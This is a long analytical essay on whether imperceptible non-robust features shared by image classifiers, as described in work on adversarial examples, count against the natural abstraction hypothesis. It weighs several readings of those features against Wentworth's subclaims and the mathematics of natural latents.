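# Whether imperceptible shared features count against the natural abstraction hypothesis

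## The hypothesis, the shared features and three ways to read them

The natural abstraction hypothesis is a conjecture about where concepts come from. It holds that the world has compact summaries, useful for prediction, and that a wide variety of cognitive systems (people, animals, neural networks) converge on using them. John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, developed the idea in a long series of online posts. An abstraction, in his sense, leaves out most of the detail of a thing and keeps what helps to predict other things. In a set of slides titled *Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, he describes abstracting as summarising the information in one part of the world that is relevant to things far away. He says that such summaries turn out to be short, and that something like this has to be true fairly often for science to work at all.

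His standard example, which he works through in *Anatomy of a Gear*, is a gear turning in a gearbox. A small patch of the metal contains an enormous number of atoms, each with its own velocity. One atom's motion is correlated with its neighbours' motion and with very little else, so knowing it exactly would tell an observer almost nothing about a patch on the far side of the gear. But the average motion of all the atoms in the patch gives a decent estimate of how fast the gear is turning, and that speed is a good guide to the average motion in every other patch and in the next gear along. An observer can therefore estimate the rotation speed from any patch of the gear.

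This is why minds built very differently might end up with the same short list of concepts. In *Natural Abstractions*, a summary and critique of Wentworth's work, Erik Jenner, Leon Lang and Lawrence Chan (2023) point out that one observer may track a gear's speed and another its mass or temperature, but none will track the thermal motion of a particular atom. They also explain that alignment researchers care because, if people and AI systems form similar abstractions, human concepts should have fairly simple counterparts inside the AI systems, where people can look for them.

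### Adversarial examples

Image classifiers, the networks that sort photographs into categories such as dogs, cats and pandas, seem to support the hypothesis because their labels for ordinary photographs mostly match ours. Adversarial examples are a problem for this argument. These are inputs that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a model misclassifies them. In *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, the philosopher Cameron Buckner (2020) describes the most famous one, in which researchers altered the pixels in a picture of a panda too faintly for a person to detect, and the network classified it as a gibbon with 99.3% confidence.

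*Ironing Out the Squiggles* explains that attackers make adversarial examples by reversing the training procedure. To train a network, engineers calculate how its error would change if each internal parameter moved a little, then move the parameters to reduce the error. An attacker leaves the parameters alone and calculates how the error would change if each pixel were slightly lighter or darker, then moves every pixel a tiny step in the direction that increases the error. No single step is noticeable, but their effects on the error add up.

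Researchers at first thought these failures were quirks of individual networks. Buckner describes their surprise at finding that an example made for one network often misled others, including networks whose parameters the attacker had never seen, and that the others even gave the same wrong label. This is called transfer, and it is hard to explain if the failures are quirks, because separate networks would be unlikely to share the same one.

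In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) proposed that the networks agree because they have all learned the same patterns in photographs. These patterns predict the right label on new images as well as old, but a small change to an image can make them predict the wrong one. They supported this with experiments in which networks learned to classify images from such patterns alone. Most of what follows depends on the paper's definitions.

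### Useful, robust and non-robust features

In the simplest case, every image $x$ has a label $y$ that is either $+1$ or $-1$, say dog or cat. Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any function $f$ from images to numbers. Snout length could be a feature, and so could a weighted sum of pixel values that no language has a word for. To make features comparable, they rescale each one to have a mean of zero and a variance of one over the data.

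A feature is useful if it correlates with the correct label:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\,[\,y\cdot f(x)\,]\;\ge\;\rho,\qquad \rho>0.$$

The formula multiplies the feature's value by the label and averages the product over images drawn from the data distribution $\mathcal{D}$. If the feature tends to be positive on dogs and negative on cats, most of these products are positive and so is the average. The higher the average, the better the feature predicts the label.

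A feature is robustly useful if the correlation survives the worst that an adversary can do within set limits:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\inf_{\delta\in\Delta(x)} y\cdot f(x+\delta)\Big]\;\ge\;\gamma,\qquad \gamma>0.$$

Here $\Delta(x)$ is the set of changes the adversary may make to the image, typically all those whose total size stays under a small bound. For each image, the adversary picks the allowed change $\delta$ that weakens the feature most, and the average is taken after these changes are made.

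A useful non-robust feature passes the first test with $\rho$ clearly above zero, but fails the second for every $\gamma \geq 0$. This means it points to the wrong class, on average, after the adversary has changed the input.

Suppose snout length averages $+0.8$ on dogs and $-0.8$ on cats, and the allowed changes can shift it by up to 0.1 on any image. Its usefulness is 0.8 on untouched images and 0.7 under attack, so it is robust. Now suppose a faint texture averages $+0.3$ on dogs and $-0.3$ on cats, but the allowed changes can shift it by up to 0.5 on any image. Its usefulness is 0.3 on untouched images and $-0.2$ under attack.

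In this scheme, a classifier multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results and uses the sign of the total to choose a class. Ordinary training rewards features only for their usefulness, so it does not discourage the network from using the faint texture. Ilyas and colleagues remark that a tail or a pair of ears is no more natural to a classifier than any other feature that predicts equally well. An attacker can change the sign of the total by flipping enough of the fragile features.

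People enter the formulas only indirectly, when a researcher chooses which changes to include in $\Delta$, usually ones too small to matter to a person. A different $\Delta$ can move the same feature from one category to the other.

The definitions also admit some unintended cases. A mixture of snout length and a large dose of some useless quantity that an adversary can easily flip can count as a useful non-robust feature, although all of its predictive power comes from snout length. Ilyas and colleagues concede this point, which they credit to Gabriel Goh, but reply that such features could not have produced their experimental results. They also concede that some adversarial examples exploit no non-robust feature. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls these "adversarial bugs" and describes them as blind spots in one particular set of weights. Such blind spots are not evidence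 of convergence, so the question about natural abstractions concerns the adversarial examples that do work through features in the data.

### Non-robust, imperceptible, unintelligible

Writers on this subject often fail to distinguish three properties of features: being brittle, being imperceptible to humans and being incomprehensible to them. In their abstract, Ilyas and colleagues call the features "brittle and (thus) incomprehensible to humans", inferring the second property from the first in a parenthesis. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) divides features into robust ones that people perceive and non-robust ones that they do not, and adds that the non-robust ones look like noise and mean nothing to humans. Buckner at one point uses "non-robust" to mean whatever humans, for one reason or another, cannot recognise.

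By definition, a feature can be non-robust, imperceptible or unintelligible without being either of the other two. Whether a feature is non-robust depends on a function, a dataset and a list of allowed changes. It is imperceptible if people do not notice it under normal viewing, and unintelligible if they cannot make sense of it even when they see it plainly.

Suppose most of the dog photographs in a collection come from one agency, which prints a small watermark in the corner. The watermark predicts the label, and anyone can see and read it. But it is non-robust against an adversary who may alter a few pixels, because the adversary can remove it from the dog photographs and add it to the cat photographs.

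Buckner's example of bird plumage suggests that a feature can be imperceptible to people and still robust. Many animals are tetrachromats, with an additional kind of colour-detecting cell in the retina, and feathers that look drab to a person may look vivid to them. The physical difference they detect can be large. When it is, a small alteration would not remove it, and a camera with the right sensor could detect it quite reliably.

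People can see other patterns but can't interpret them. Buckner describes a pair of spectacles with a pattern printed on the frames. When a 40-year-old man wore them, a face-recognition network identified him as the actress Milla Jovovich 87% of the time, though people do not see an actress in the pattern.

In *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, Springer and colleagues (2021) hypothesise that non-robust features typically respond to small patterns that look meaningless alone but are entangled with larger patterns that people recognise. A few pixels of fine texture, for example, might mean nothing to someone who sees them in isolation but make sense once that person learns they are the edge of a tuft of fur. Springer and colleagues conclude that these features may be more interpretable than adversarial examples make them look.

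Nobody sees the change, $\delta$, in the doctored panda picture. But the feature that $\delta$ flips may be much stronger in ordinary photographs, so it isn't necessarily invisible there.

### The puzzle and the readings

Ilyas and colleagues explain the transfer of adversarial examples between networks by proposing that networks with different architectures, trained on separately drawn samples of images, come to rely on similar non-robust features. On their account, these features are in the data distribution, so different learners are likely to find them. On its face, this convergence is what the natural abstraction hypothesis predicts for several learners in one environment. But the hypothesis also holds that the abstractions in human thought and language are among the natural ones, and people do not seem to use these features.

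The shared features don't outright contradict the hypothesis, since Jenner and his co-authors say explicitly that people need not already use every natural abstraction. Still, if the agreement among networks counts as convergence, humans don't share in it. Whether that is evidence for the hypothesis, against it, or neither depends on what the features are, and there are at least three ways to read them.

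The most damaging reading, the missing-concept reading, is that the networks share abstractions that people lack. Assessing it requires distinguishing cues from concepts. A cue is a pattern in the input from which an observer infers something, and a concept is the thing inferred. Someone with no sense of smell misses one cue to a fire but still has the concept of fire. Likewise, people can overlook a pattern that helps a network recognize dogs and still have the concept of a dog. For the missing-concept reading to hold, the shared features would have to be concepts themselves, or evidence of them. Those concepts would be summaries that the networks use to predict something about the world and that have no counterpart in human thought. Someone who has never seen snow also lacks a concept, but can pick it up from a few examples, and Jenner and colleagues treat such cases as harmless to the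 hypothesis. The features would therefore count heavily against the hypothesis only if people failed to pick them up even after a proper look.

On the resolution reading, the features are natural abstractions, or signs of them, that are too fine for human senses. *Abstractions are not Natural*, itself a criticism of the hypothesis, says that two systems can be expected to converge only if they observe the world through apparatus similar enough to let in about the same information. A person who had only a sense of smell would presumably form different abstractions from someone who could see. A classifier receives the exact numerical value of every pixel, which a person looking at the same picture on a screen does not. Buckner suggests two reasons why people might miss the features: our perceptual acuity may be too low, or our minds may be unable to grasp patterns distributed over the whole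 image. The resolution reading needs the first to be the main reason. It also needs the features to summarise something that matters beyond the pixels they sit in, as the rotation speed does for the gear, and it needs people to be able to use them once an instrument has made them visible. If all that is so, the networks have found abstractions that people would share if they could perceive them, and the features don't count against the hypothesis.

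On the redundancy reading, the features are fine-grained information, like the velocity of a single atom, that one cannot recover from separate parts of the image, so they were never candidates for natural abstractions. Wentworth's mathematical account of these abstractions includes conditions meant to exclude such information. If this reading is right, the agreement among networks reflects what helps to classify photographs and doesn't bear on the hypothesis. But the reading requires that the conditions be part of the hypothesis, rather than one of several attempts to make it precise. It also requires that the features fail those conditions, which must be shown separately because it doesn't follow from their being non-robust. Ilyas and colleagues define robustness by what happens to a feature under attack, which leaves open how many parts of the image carry it. A pattern could be faint and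 easy to flip, yet present in every patch of the image.

All three readings assume that the features belong to the things photographed, but the features may instead be artifacts. Buckner complains that the debate has considered only signal and noise, when engineers who work with signals have long recognised this third option. A viewer can infer from a lens flare where the light source is and how strong it is, but the flare is not part of the scene, and its appearance depends as much on the lens as on the light source. His other example is the Gibbs phenomenon. When one approximates a signal that jumps suddenly by adding up a finite number of smooth waves, the sum overshoots next to the jump. The overshoot is an excellent guide to where the jump is, but it gives the wrong value for the signal at that spot. Artifacts like these can be highly predictive, so a feature that predicts labels well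 may still be an artifact.

An artifact could come from the dataset, as the agency's watermark does. Springer and colleagues allow for non-robust features of this type, which are predictive but unrelated to the robust ones. Every network trained on the agency's photographs would learn the watermark, so they would agree because of the agency's habits. Such a feature should be useless on new photographs that other people collected in another way.

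The shared features could also come from the training. The post *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis*, from May 2026, compares this to evolution. Sharks and dolphins have similar bodies because both have to move fast through water, but the shape also depends on having a spine. Squid hunt in the same sea without one and look nothing like them. Networks might likewise resemble one another because they have similar architectures and objectives, in which case their agreement is evidence about how people currently build networks and only weak evidence about the world. Buckner recommends varying the design to see which features survive, but warns that one first has to know which design choices produce which features, or one may vary the wrong ones. Even then, if a feature disappears when the architecture changes, it may have been an artifact of the old architecture, or the new one may be unable to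 detect something real, as people are unable to see the colours in the plumage.

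## What the hypothesis commits its defenders to

Whether the shared features count against the natural abstraction hypothesis depends on what its defenders have claimed, and their wording has softened over the years. Wentworth (2021), in *Testing the Natural Abstraction Hypothesis: Project Intro*, split the hypothesis into three claims: short summaries exist (abstractability), many kinds of minds tend to learn them (convergence), and they are the abstractions people use in everyday thought and language (human-compatibility). Callum McDougall (2021), in *The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis: Implications and Evidence*, uses the same division.

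Read literally, this version of human-compatibility equates natural abstractions with human ones, so a single natural abstraction that people lack would refute it. On the missing-concept reading, the shared features would be such abstractions. But when Filan asked Wentworth to restate the hypothesis in *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth* (2022), he said that natural abstractions are "basically the abstractions which humans use for the most part". A year later Jenner and colleagues, who checked their account with Wentworth in person, no longer equated the two. In their version, the abstractions people use are natural, but there may be other natural abstractions that people don't use, which makes the hypothesis much harder to refute.

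### The four subclaims

Jenner and colleagues divide the universality claim, the part of the hypothesis about convergence, into four subclaims, which they number 1a to 1d.

Subclaim 1a is that most cognitive systems learn subsets of the same abstractions. For example, people treat a computer chip as a logical circuit and ignore the individual electrons. According to 1a, another kind of mind would not throw the circuit away and keep some other part of the information, because a large class of systems all draw on one fairly small body of information and none of them represent the rest. If 1a is true and the shared features are abstractions, we would expect networks to agree. Two systems may still differ because they learn different subsets, but 1a rules out each kind of system having private abstractions that no other kind would ever use.

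The hypothesis also depends on what counts as the same abstraction. Jenner and colleagues point out that two systems could hold the same information in forms too different to translate feasibly, for example if one system has encrypted it. The hypothesis is interesting only if the abstractions are recognisably alike. Networks that share non-robust features seem to meet this standard, because the same change to an image often pushes them towards the same wrong label.

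Subclaim 1b is that the set of natural abstractions is roughly discrete. One could combine a gear's rotation speed and temperature in any proportion to define a continuous range of quantities. According to 1b, cognitive systems track the speed and the temperature but not the combinations. Jenner and colleagues allow for some variation, because minds with different values and surroundings may do best with slightly different versions of an abstraction, but not so much that neighbouring abstractions merge.

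*Ironing Out the Squiggles* describes a toy problem that suggests what a failure of discreteness might look like. A network has to learn which of two concentric spheres, with radii of 1 and 1.3, each point lies on in a space of many dimensions. A person would soon notice that only the distance from the centre matters. The network instead learned one of the countless ellipsoids that are almost spheres. This ellipsoid separated nearly all the points correctly but crossed the spheres in places, so the network misclassified some points. If a network's concept of a dog is similarly very close to ours but never quite the same, then adversarial examples count against 1b even if no network has a concept that people lack.

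Subclaim 1c is that general-purpose systems, such as people, can learn all the natural abstractions, including those they don't currently use. So a person who has never seen snow doesn't count against the hypothesis. Jenner and colleagues add that a larger system may track things in more detail than a human mind can handle. In a comment under McDougall's post, Wentworth makes a similar exception for machines with so much hardware that some of their abstractions can't fit in a human brain.

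That exception would be hard to apply here. The image classifiers that learn non-robust features are tiny compared with a brain, so the features are unlikely to be too large for people to learn, though they may come in a form that human vision handles badly. McDougall also reports that Wentworth has a quick check for whether something is probably a natural abstraction: whether people can usually tell what he is talking about from a few examples, without a formal definition. One could apply the same check to a non-robust feature by magnifying it until it is visible, showing people a few images with and without it, and asking them to sort new ones.

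Subclaim 1d is that people and machine-learning models both belong to the class of systems that use natural abstractions. It doesn't require people to use all of them, so it is easy to satisfy on its own, but it is more demanding when combined with the other subclaims. If the networks' features are natural abstractions, people must be able to pick them up unless the features are too complex. If people can't pick up features that are simple enough, a defender has to say that those features aren't natural abstractions. But then it is unclear why so many networks learned them, since 1a implies that natural abstractions are most of what such systems learn.

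No theorem establishes these predictions, which for now depend on informal arguments about why learners should converge. Wentworth hopes for what he calls selection theorems, which would show that any system under a certain selection pressure develops a certain property. Jenner and colleagues found none that implied any form of the universality claim, and no result showing that natural abstractions are discrete.

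Wentworth gave Filan one such argument. He said a system can perform a task perfectly without any sensible concepts, because it could encrypt everything on the way in and decrypt it on the way out, with what looks like noise in between. Yet people seem to converge on similar concepts. A baby learns the word "apple" from one or two examples, although there are about $2^{2^{1{,}000{,}000}}$ ways of sorting one-megabyte images into apples and everything else. Babies must therefore start with some idea of which things are likely to have names. Wentworth infers that something besides good performance favours natural abstractions, and he suggests that this is a combination of broadness and robustness. A solution is broad if many nearby settings of the system's parameters work about as well, and robust if it keeps working when the data change a little.

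Non-robust features are awkward for this argument on either reading of "change a little". If the phrase covers what an adversary does to an image, selection for robustness should eliminate these features, yet networks have converged on them. But Wentworth may have meant milder changes, such as a new set of photographs. Non-robust features survive those, so by that standard they are robust enough to be natural, and a defender has to explain why people don't use them.

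### One set of abstractions or several

The subclaims leave open how much two minds' subsets must overlap. McDougall borrows a helpful distinction from John Maxwell between unique and useful versions of the hypothesis. On the unique version, each thing has one definitive abstraction, and people and AI systems will converge on it. On the useful version, only a limited number of abstractions work well for prediction, few enough that an AI system will probably find the human ones if it searches widely.

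McDougall applies the distinction to differences between human cultures. Polynesian sailors developed navigation concepts so unlike those of modern sailors that each group would struggle to follow the other's thinking. This counts against the unique version, since human minds are very similar compared with the range of possible minds. But the useful version can still hold if both groups chose from the same stock of concepts, and their tools and goals determined which ones they chose.

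A defender could say the same about networks and people, but the pattern of choices would still need an explanation. If each learner picked from the available features more or less at random, networks would differ from one another about as much as they differ from us. Instead, networks tend to pick the same features as one another, so the choice probably depends on something they share and people lack. It might be that they learn from still photographs, receive exact pixel values, or are trained only to give the right label.

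The useful version is compatible with any of these explanations and almost any other pattern of agreement, so it predicts very little about non-robust features. The unique version is easier to refute because it predicts that networks and people will rely on more and more of the same features as both become more capable.

### McDougall's reply

McDougall grants that the findings of Ilyas and colleagues on non-robust features seem to undermine the hypothesis, but he doesn't consider them a significant challenge.

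McDougall's reply relies on a graph by Chris Olah, who studies the inner workings of neural networks, of how easy models are to interpret as they become more powerful. Very simple models, such as a straight line fitted to data, are easy to understand. Somewhat stronger ones are harder, because they can't express the concepts they need and use confused ones instead. As models approach human level, their concepts become more like ours and they get easier to interpret again. Beyond that they may become harder, as their concepts go beyond ours. McDougall places adversarial examples in the dip before human level, which he calls the "valley of confused abstractions".

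But he attributes these networks' confusion to the geometry of their training data rather than to weakness in the networks. He draws on a simplified model from Ilyas and colleagues in which each class is a cloud of points. The boundary between the clouds can run very close to their centres, so that a small change moves a typical dog image to the cat side.

Suppose that a photograph consists of just two measurements. Snout length averages $+1$ on dogs and $-1$ on cats, with a standard deviation of 1 within each class. A faint texture averages only $+0.1$ on dogs and $-0.1$ on cats, but it varies so little that its standard deviation is 0.05. If dogs and cats are equally common, and both measurements follow bell curves and vary independently within each class, the best possible classifier weights each measurement by its average on dogs divided by its variance:

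$$w_{\text{snout}}=\frac{1}{1^2}=1,\qquad w_{\text{texture}}=\frac{0.1}{0.05^2}=40.$$

Snout length alone would give the right answer for about 84% of the photographs, and the texture alone for about 98%, so a classifier trained for accuracy will rely mostly on the texture. An average dog scores $1\times 1+40\times 0.1=5$, and any score above zero is classified as a dog. An adversary who reduces the texture by 0.2 lowers the score to $-3$. Shortening the snout by 0.2 would lower it only to 4.8.

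This explains why separate networks agree. The averages and spreads in the data determine the best classifier's weights, so any learner flexible enough to find that classifier will end up with similar weights, whatever its architecture. In the two-spheres problem, by contrast, the data don't favour any particular ellipsoid, and two networks that both miss the sphere have no obvious reason to miss it in the same places. A lack of precision can therefore explain why adversarial examples exist, but it is a weaker explanation of why they transfer.

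A classifier of this kind is the best one available for the data, which is a difficulty for McDougall. A learner that ignored the texture, as a person might, would make many more mistakes. McDougall writes that the data cause the boundary to misidentify the dimensions that are meaningful to humans. But whether those are also the natural dimensions is the point in dispute, so a defender can't simply use them as the standard for judging the network wrong.

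In *Discussion and Author Responses*, their reply to critics, Ilyas and colleagues describe a case in which the charge of confusion would be fair. They imagine a classifier that puts a large weight on a feature that doesn't help with natural images. An attacker can exploit the feature, but a second classifier trained only on the attacker's images would do badly on real ones, because it would have learned to depend on that useless feature. In their experiments, the second classifier did well. They conclude that a model may not need any information that people would regard as meaningful to do well on standard image datasets.

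McDougall can still say that collections of photographs are a poor sample of the world. He agrees with Ilyas and colleagues that engineers who want robust and interpretable models will have to build human expectations into training explicitly. He thinks more data alone would not be enough, because the available data don't express many of our concepts. On this view, the networks do share features, but these are features of photographs, so one would expect networks that learn from something richer to lose at least some of them.

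*Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* suggests that networks trained on richer data might well still keep their non-robust features. If these features typically respond to small patterns entangled with larger ones, and not only to statistical artifacts in a dataset, then the small patterns would appear with real dogs in any medium detailed enough to record them.

McDougall's remedy also creates a problem for the hypothesis, because if networks form human-like concepts only after someone has built in human expectations, the environment isn't what produces the convergence. Wentworth seems to have noticed this problem. In a comment under the post, he disputes McDougall's remark that the hypothesis applies only to minds with similar prior expectations, arguing that the data should swamp the effect of those expectations in an extremely wide range of cases. This commits him to saying that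 enough data of the right kind would lead networks to human concepts without built-in human expectations.

McDougall also applies the idea of a valley to other disagreements between networks and people. Image classifiers tend to rely more on texture than on shape, which he attributes to their architecture and to their training on still images, whereas humans evolved seeing moving ones. The same neuron sometimes responds to cats' faces, the fronts of cars and spiders' legs, possibly because the network has too little room for all the concepts it needs. With so many possible causes, almost any disagreement could belong in the valley, so the explanation is testable only when it specifies a cause. McDougall does this for texture, where he expects networks trained on video to recognise shapes better and to be more robust.

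### Harwood's objection and Wentworth's answer

In *Abstractions are not Natural* (November 2024), Alfred Harwood says he believes that when cognitive systems converge, they do so almost entirely because they are alike. He varies one condition at a time and asks whether a defender of the hypothesis would accept the resulting disagreement as evidence against it.

Harwood first considers two systems that differ only in their cameras, one colour and one black-and-white. If only the first acquires an abstraction for blue, nobody would count that against the hypothesis. He then asks readers to consider how many natural-seeming abstractions they would have missed if they had been born with much coarser senses. This supports the resolution reading, because if coarser senses would have given us fewer abstractions, finer ones might give us more, and networks may already have some of the ones we lack.

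He next illustrates constraints and goals with a game on a grid of 36 pixels. The player can turn each pixel black or white, and scores a point for every black pixel in the top half and every white one in the bottom half. A program with plenty of memory can list what to do at each pixel, but one that has to be short will do better to group the pixels into a top half and a bottom half, so it needs an abstraction that the longer program doesn't. If the points are instead for black pixels in the inner square and white ones around the rim, the short program will probably group the pixels into a square and a rim.

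A defender who excuses all these cases can claim only that systems converge if they have similar senses, environments, constraints and goals. Harwood thinks this comes dangerously close to a "Trivial Abstractions Hypothesis", on which systems converge if they are exactly the same in every respect. Networks trained to classify the same kind of photographs nearly meet these conditions. On his view, it is unsurprising that they agree with one another and that people, who meet hardly any of the conditions, don't agree with them.

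In the comments, Wentworth accepts only one of the exceptions without reservation, that the systems must interact with mostly the same environment. He says different senses don't rule out convergence but do raise the level of capability it requires. People can't see infrared light or radio waves, but both became useful abstractions as our capabilities grew. Another commenter similarly says that deaf-blind people, some of whom follow speech by touch, can in practice handle all the abstractions that other people can.

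Wentworth also expects systems with different constraints or goals to converge, provided that they are under pressure to develop fairly general abilities and actually develop them. He says that a failure to converge under these conditions is among the most canonical findings that would falsify the hypothesis. Narrower or weaker systems will typically use some subset of the natural abstractions, and similar senses or goals will make their subsets more alike.

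He also grants that a system could model the world without natural abstractions, but says it would need exponentially more computing power, enormous amounts of data, or both. Reasoning that is both efficient and correct, he says, uses natural abstractions. By this test, non-robust features look more natural than a defender might want, because networks find them in ordinary photographs with ordinary training and use them to label new photographs correctly. A defender could object that a feature isn't correct if an adversary can so easily use it to fool the network. But that would make resistance to adversaries part of the definition of a natural abstraction, and Wentworth doesn't mention that requirement in his reply.

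### Whether an image classifier is a fair test

By the standard of Wentworth's reply, an image classifier is plainly a narrow system. His other remarks on which systems should converge leave it unclear whether classifiers are included. When Filan asked him which agents the hypothesis covers, he said that the mathematics did not yet address the question, but that he had begun to think of agents as things that optimise what happens at a distance. He was less interested in anything that only affects a centimetre or so around it. A classifier, which only outputs labels, hardly seems to qualify. Yet in 2023 Jenner and colleagues gave his hypothesis at the time as "distributed systems produced by local selection pressures". That seems to fit a classifier well, since it has many simple units that training adjusts in small steps.

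Defenders have also relied on fairly narrow networks when the results supported the hypothesis. Jenner and colleagues cite as evidence that researchers have found a concept of trees in networks that generate images, and human chess concepts in AlphaZero, which plays board games. Wentworth told Filan that, if the hypothesis holds, one should be able to find representations of natural abstractions inside neural networks. It would be odd to count these networks when their concepts match human ones but dismiss image classifiers as too narrow when theirs don't.

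There is some justification for treating the cases differently, but it doesn't help much with non-robust features. Wentworth claims that narrow systems use a subset of the natural abstractions. If a classifier lacks some human concept, this proves nothing, because its subset may not include that concept. But if the claim is right, every abstraction the classifier does use should be a natural one. If it relies on one that isn't, and many other classifiers rely on it too, that counts against the hypothesis however narrow they are.

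Agreement between networks and people is also weaker evidence than it looks, for a reason Wentworth gives in his 2021 post. If a dataset contains pictures with English captions, training a network to predict the captions will favor English-language abstractions. CLIP, OpenAI's network for connecting images with text, has a neuron that responds to photographs and sketches of Spider-Man and to the written word "spider". McDougall counts this as support for at least a weak form of the hypothesis. But CLIP learned from text that people wrote, so it may have got its human abstractions from people rather than from the world. Image classifiers get a little of the same help, since people choose the categories and supply the labels. They still learned features foreign to people, which makes the disagreement stronger evidence.

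### Whether the defence leaves anything to test

Harwood says that, in a combative mood, he would ask for any abstraction and then design a system that doesn't have it. Wentworth's conditions protect the hypothesis from this challenge, because a deliberately crippled system won't be very capable. But the conditions also create a risk of circular reasoning, because someone who judges a system's generality by whether it has converged on the natural abstractions will never find a general system that failed to converge.

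To avoid this, researchers would have to measure generality some other way first, for instance by the range of tasks a system can do, and then see whether more general systems share more of their abstractions with each other and with people. Harwood passes on a similar suggestion about goals from a colleague, Alex Altair, that a system's abstractions should change greatly only if its goals change drastically. Harwood liked the idea but knew of no work that quantified it.

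For narrow systems, Wentworth replies that even weak agents should choose from a specific set of abstractions rather than from a continuum. Researchers can test this on image classifiers without first deciding whether the classifiers are general, by training many networks with different designs and random starting points and comparing the non-robust features that each one learns. 1b predicts that these features will fall into a few distinct types that recur across networks. If every network has its own blend instead, then 1b is probably false of these features, and there is less agreement between networks to explain.

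Such a test could support the hypothesis or count against it. Jenner and colleagues cite work from 2023 in which Chughtai, Chan and Nanda trained networks on a task from abstract algebra. The networks learned different representations in different orders, even when they had the same architecture and received the data in the same order. A defender can say that each network found a different subset of the natural ways to do the task, which 1a permits. But the more often defenders have to say this, the less they are claiming when they say that networks converge.

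No single finding about imperceptible features would test all the subclaims. The table below lists the predictions of each subclaim and of the stronger 2021 version of human-compatibility.

| Claim | What it predicts about shared imperceptible features | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| 1a: most systems learn subsets of the same abstractions | The features either belong to the common set or are artifacts that disappear when the data or the design of the networks changes. | Each kind of network relies on private features of its own, or very different systems keep sharing a feature that summarises nothing beyond the pixels. |
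| 1b: the set is roughly discrete | Separate networks settle on the same few features, with little in between. | The features shade into one another from network to network, or the networks' versions of human concepts are always slightly different from ours. |
| 1c: general systems can learn the whole set | Once an instrument makes a feature visible, people can learn it from a few examples, provided that it is a natural abstraction and not too complex. | People still can't learn a feature after proper training, although small networks learn it easily and it predicts many things about the world. |
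| 1d: people and machine-learning models both use natural abstractions, but people need not use all of them | Networks share some features with people and also have some that people don't use. | Networks that can do a wide range of tasks rely mostly on features with no counterpart in human thought. |
| Human-compatibility in the 2021 wording: natural abstractions are the ones people use | None of the features that people lack is a natural abstraction. | One of the features turns out to be a natural abstraction, even if people can learn it later. |

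## Whether the mathematics of natural latents excludes these features

On the redundancy reading, the shared features are fine detail that cannot be recovered from separate parts of the image, like the velocity of a single atom in the gear. Wentworth and David Lorell have published exact conditions for a latent to count as natural, so this comparison can be checked.

### The redundant information claim

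The conditions grew out of the redundant information claim, which Jenner and colleagues divide into subclaims 2a to 2d.

According to 2a, natural abstractions are functions of redundant information, meaning information that can be recovered from many separate parts of a system. Not every such function is a natural abstraction, since any patch of a gear also reveals the arbitrary mixtures of speed and temperature that 1b rules out. If 2a is right, a non-robust feature must be redundant to be a natural abstraction, but redundancy doesn't guarantee that it is one.

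Subclaim 2b is about how to define redundancy formally. Wentworth's first definition starts from a set of variables, such as the pixels of an image. One picks a variable at random and replaces its value with one drawn from its distribution given the other variables. Any information about the original values that survives many rounds of this must have been present in more than one place. He later proposed using the smallest latent that makes the variables independent of one another. He told Jenner and colleagues that he was less confident in 2b than in most of the other claims.

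Subclaim 2c is that most information in the universe isn't redundant, and 2d explains why. Influences pass from neighbour to neighbour, and each step adds noise, so most details disappear over a moderate distance. A mouse fleeing from a cat doesn't need to track how each of the cat's hairs moves, because noise drowns out such small effects before they could predictably affect the mouse. This argument applies less clearly to non-robust features. If they come from the photographed animal at all, they reached the camera despite the noise and still predict the label on new photographs.

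### Mediation and redundancy

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, imagine two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about some observations but may explain them with different latents, which are unobserved variables such as the bias of a die. Wentworth and Lorell ask when Alice can be sure that her latent is a function of Bob's, so that anyone who knew the value of Bob's latent could work out hers.

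They divide the observations into parts, say $X_1$ and $X_2$. A latent $\Lambda$ mediates between the parts if they are independent given its value:

$$P[X_1,X_2\mid\Lambda]=P[X_1\mid\Lambda]\;P[X_2\mid\Lambda].$$

If a die's bias is unknown, early rolls help predict later ones because they are evidence about the bias. Someone who already knows the bias learns nothing more about the later rolls from the early ones, so the bias mediates between them.

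A latent is redundant if each part alone is enough to determine it, exactly or nearly:

$$H(\Lambda\mid X_i)\le\epsilon\quad\text{for every part } i.$$

Here $H$ is entropy, which measures in bits the average uncertainty that remains about $\Lambda$ after seeing the part. An unseen fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and a known fact has 0. Wentworth and Lorell's example is the colour of a bicycle in a photograph, which one can work out from any small patch of the bicycle.

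A natural latent satisfies both conditions. For example, the temperature of a gas at equilibrium is a natural latent over chunks of the gas that are far enough apart, because any one chunk gives a precise estimate of the temperature and the chunks have nothing else in common.

### What the theorems guarantee

Suppose that a latent $M$ mediates between two parts and that one can recover another latent, $R$, from either part. Wentworth and Lorell prove that $M$ then determines $R$. When the conditions hold only approximately, the remaining uncertainty satisfies

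$$H(R\mid M)\;\le\;\epsilon_{\text{med}}+2\,\epsilon_{\text{red}},$$

where $\epsilon_{\text{med}}$ measures how far the parts are from being independent given $M$, and $\epsilon_{\text{red}}$ is the most uncertainty about $R$ that either part leaves.

This holds because each part contains a matching copy of $R$. $M$ accounts for everything the parts have in common, including this match, so it must contain $R$. The factor of two appears because the proof adds the redundancy error once for each part.

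Wentworth and Lorell illustrate the bound with Carol, who flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes whether heads or tails came up more often, then flips it 1,000 more times. The bias mediates exactly between the two batches. The majority result of the first batch is nearly redundant, because the second batch leaves only about 0.058 bits of uncertainty about it on average, mostly from coins that are close to fair. By the theorem, the bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about Carol's majority result.

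Two natural latents over the same parts must therefore contain the same information, up to the errors. Wentworth and Lorell also prove a converse. Suppose Alice's latent mediates. She can be certain that it is a function of Bob's latent, whichever mediator he uses, only if hers is natural. Bob could use $X_1$ itself, which mediates trivially because someone who knows $X_1$ has nothing left to learn about it from $X_2$. He could equally use $X_2$. For Alice's latent to be a function of Bob's in both cases, one must be able to recover it from each part alone.

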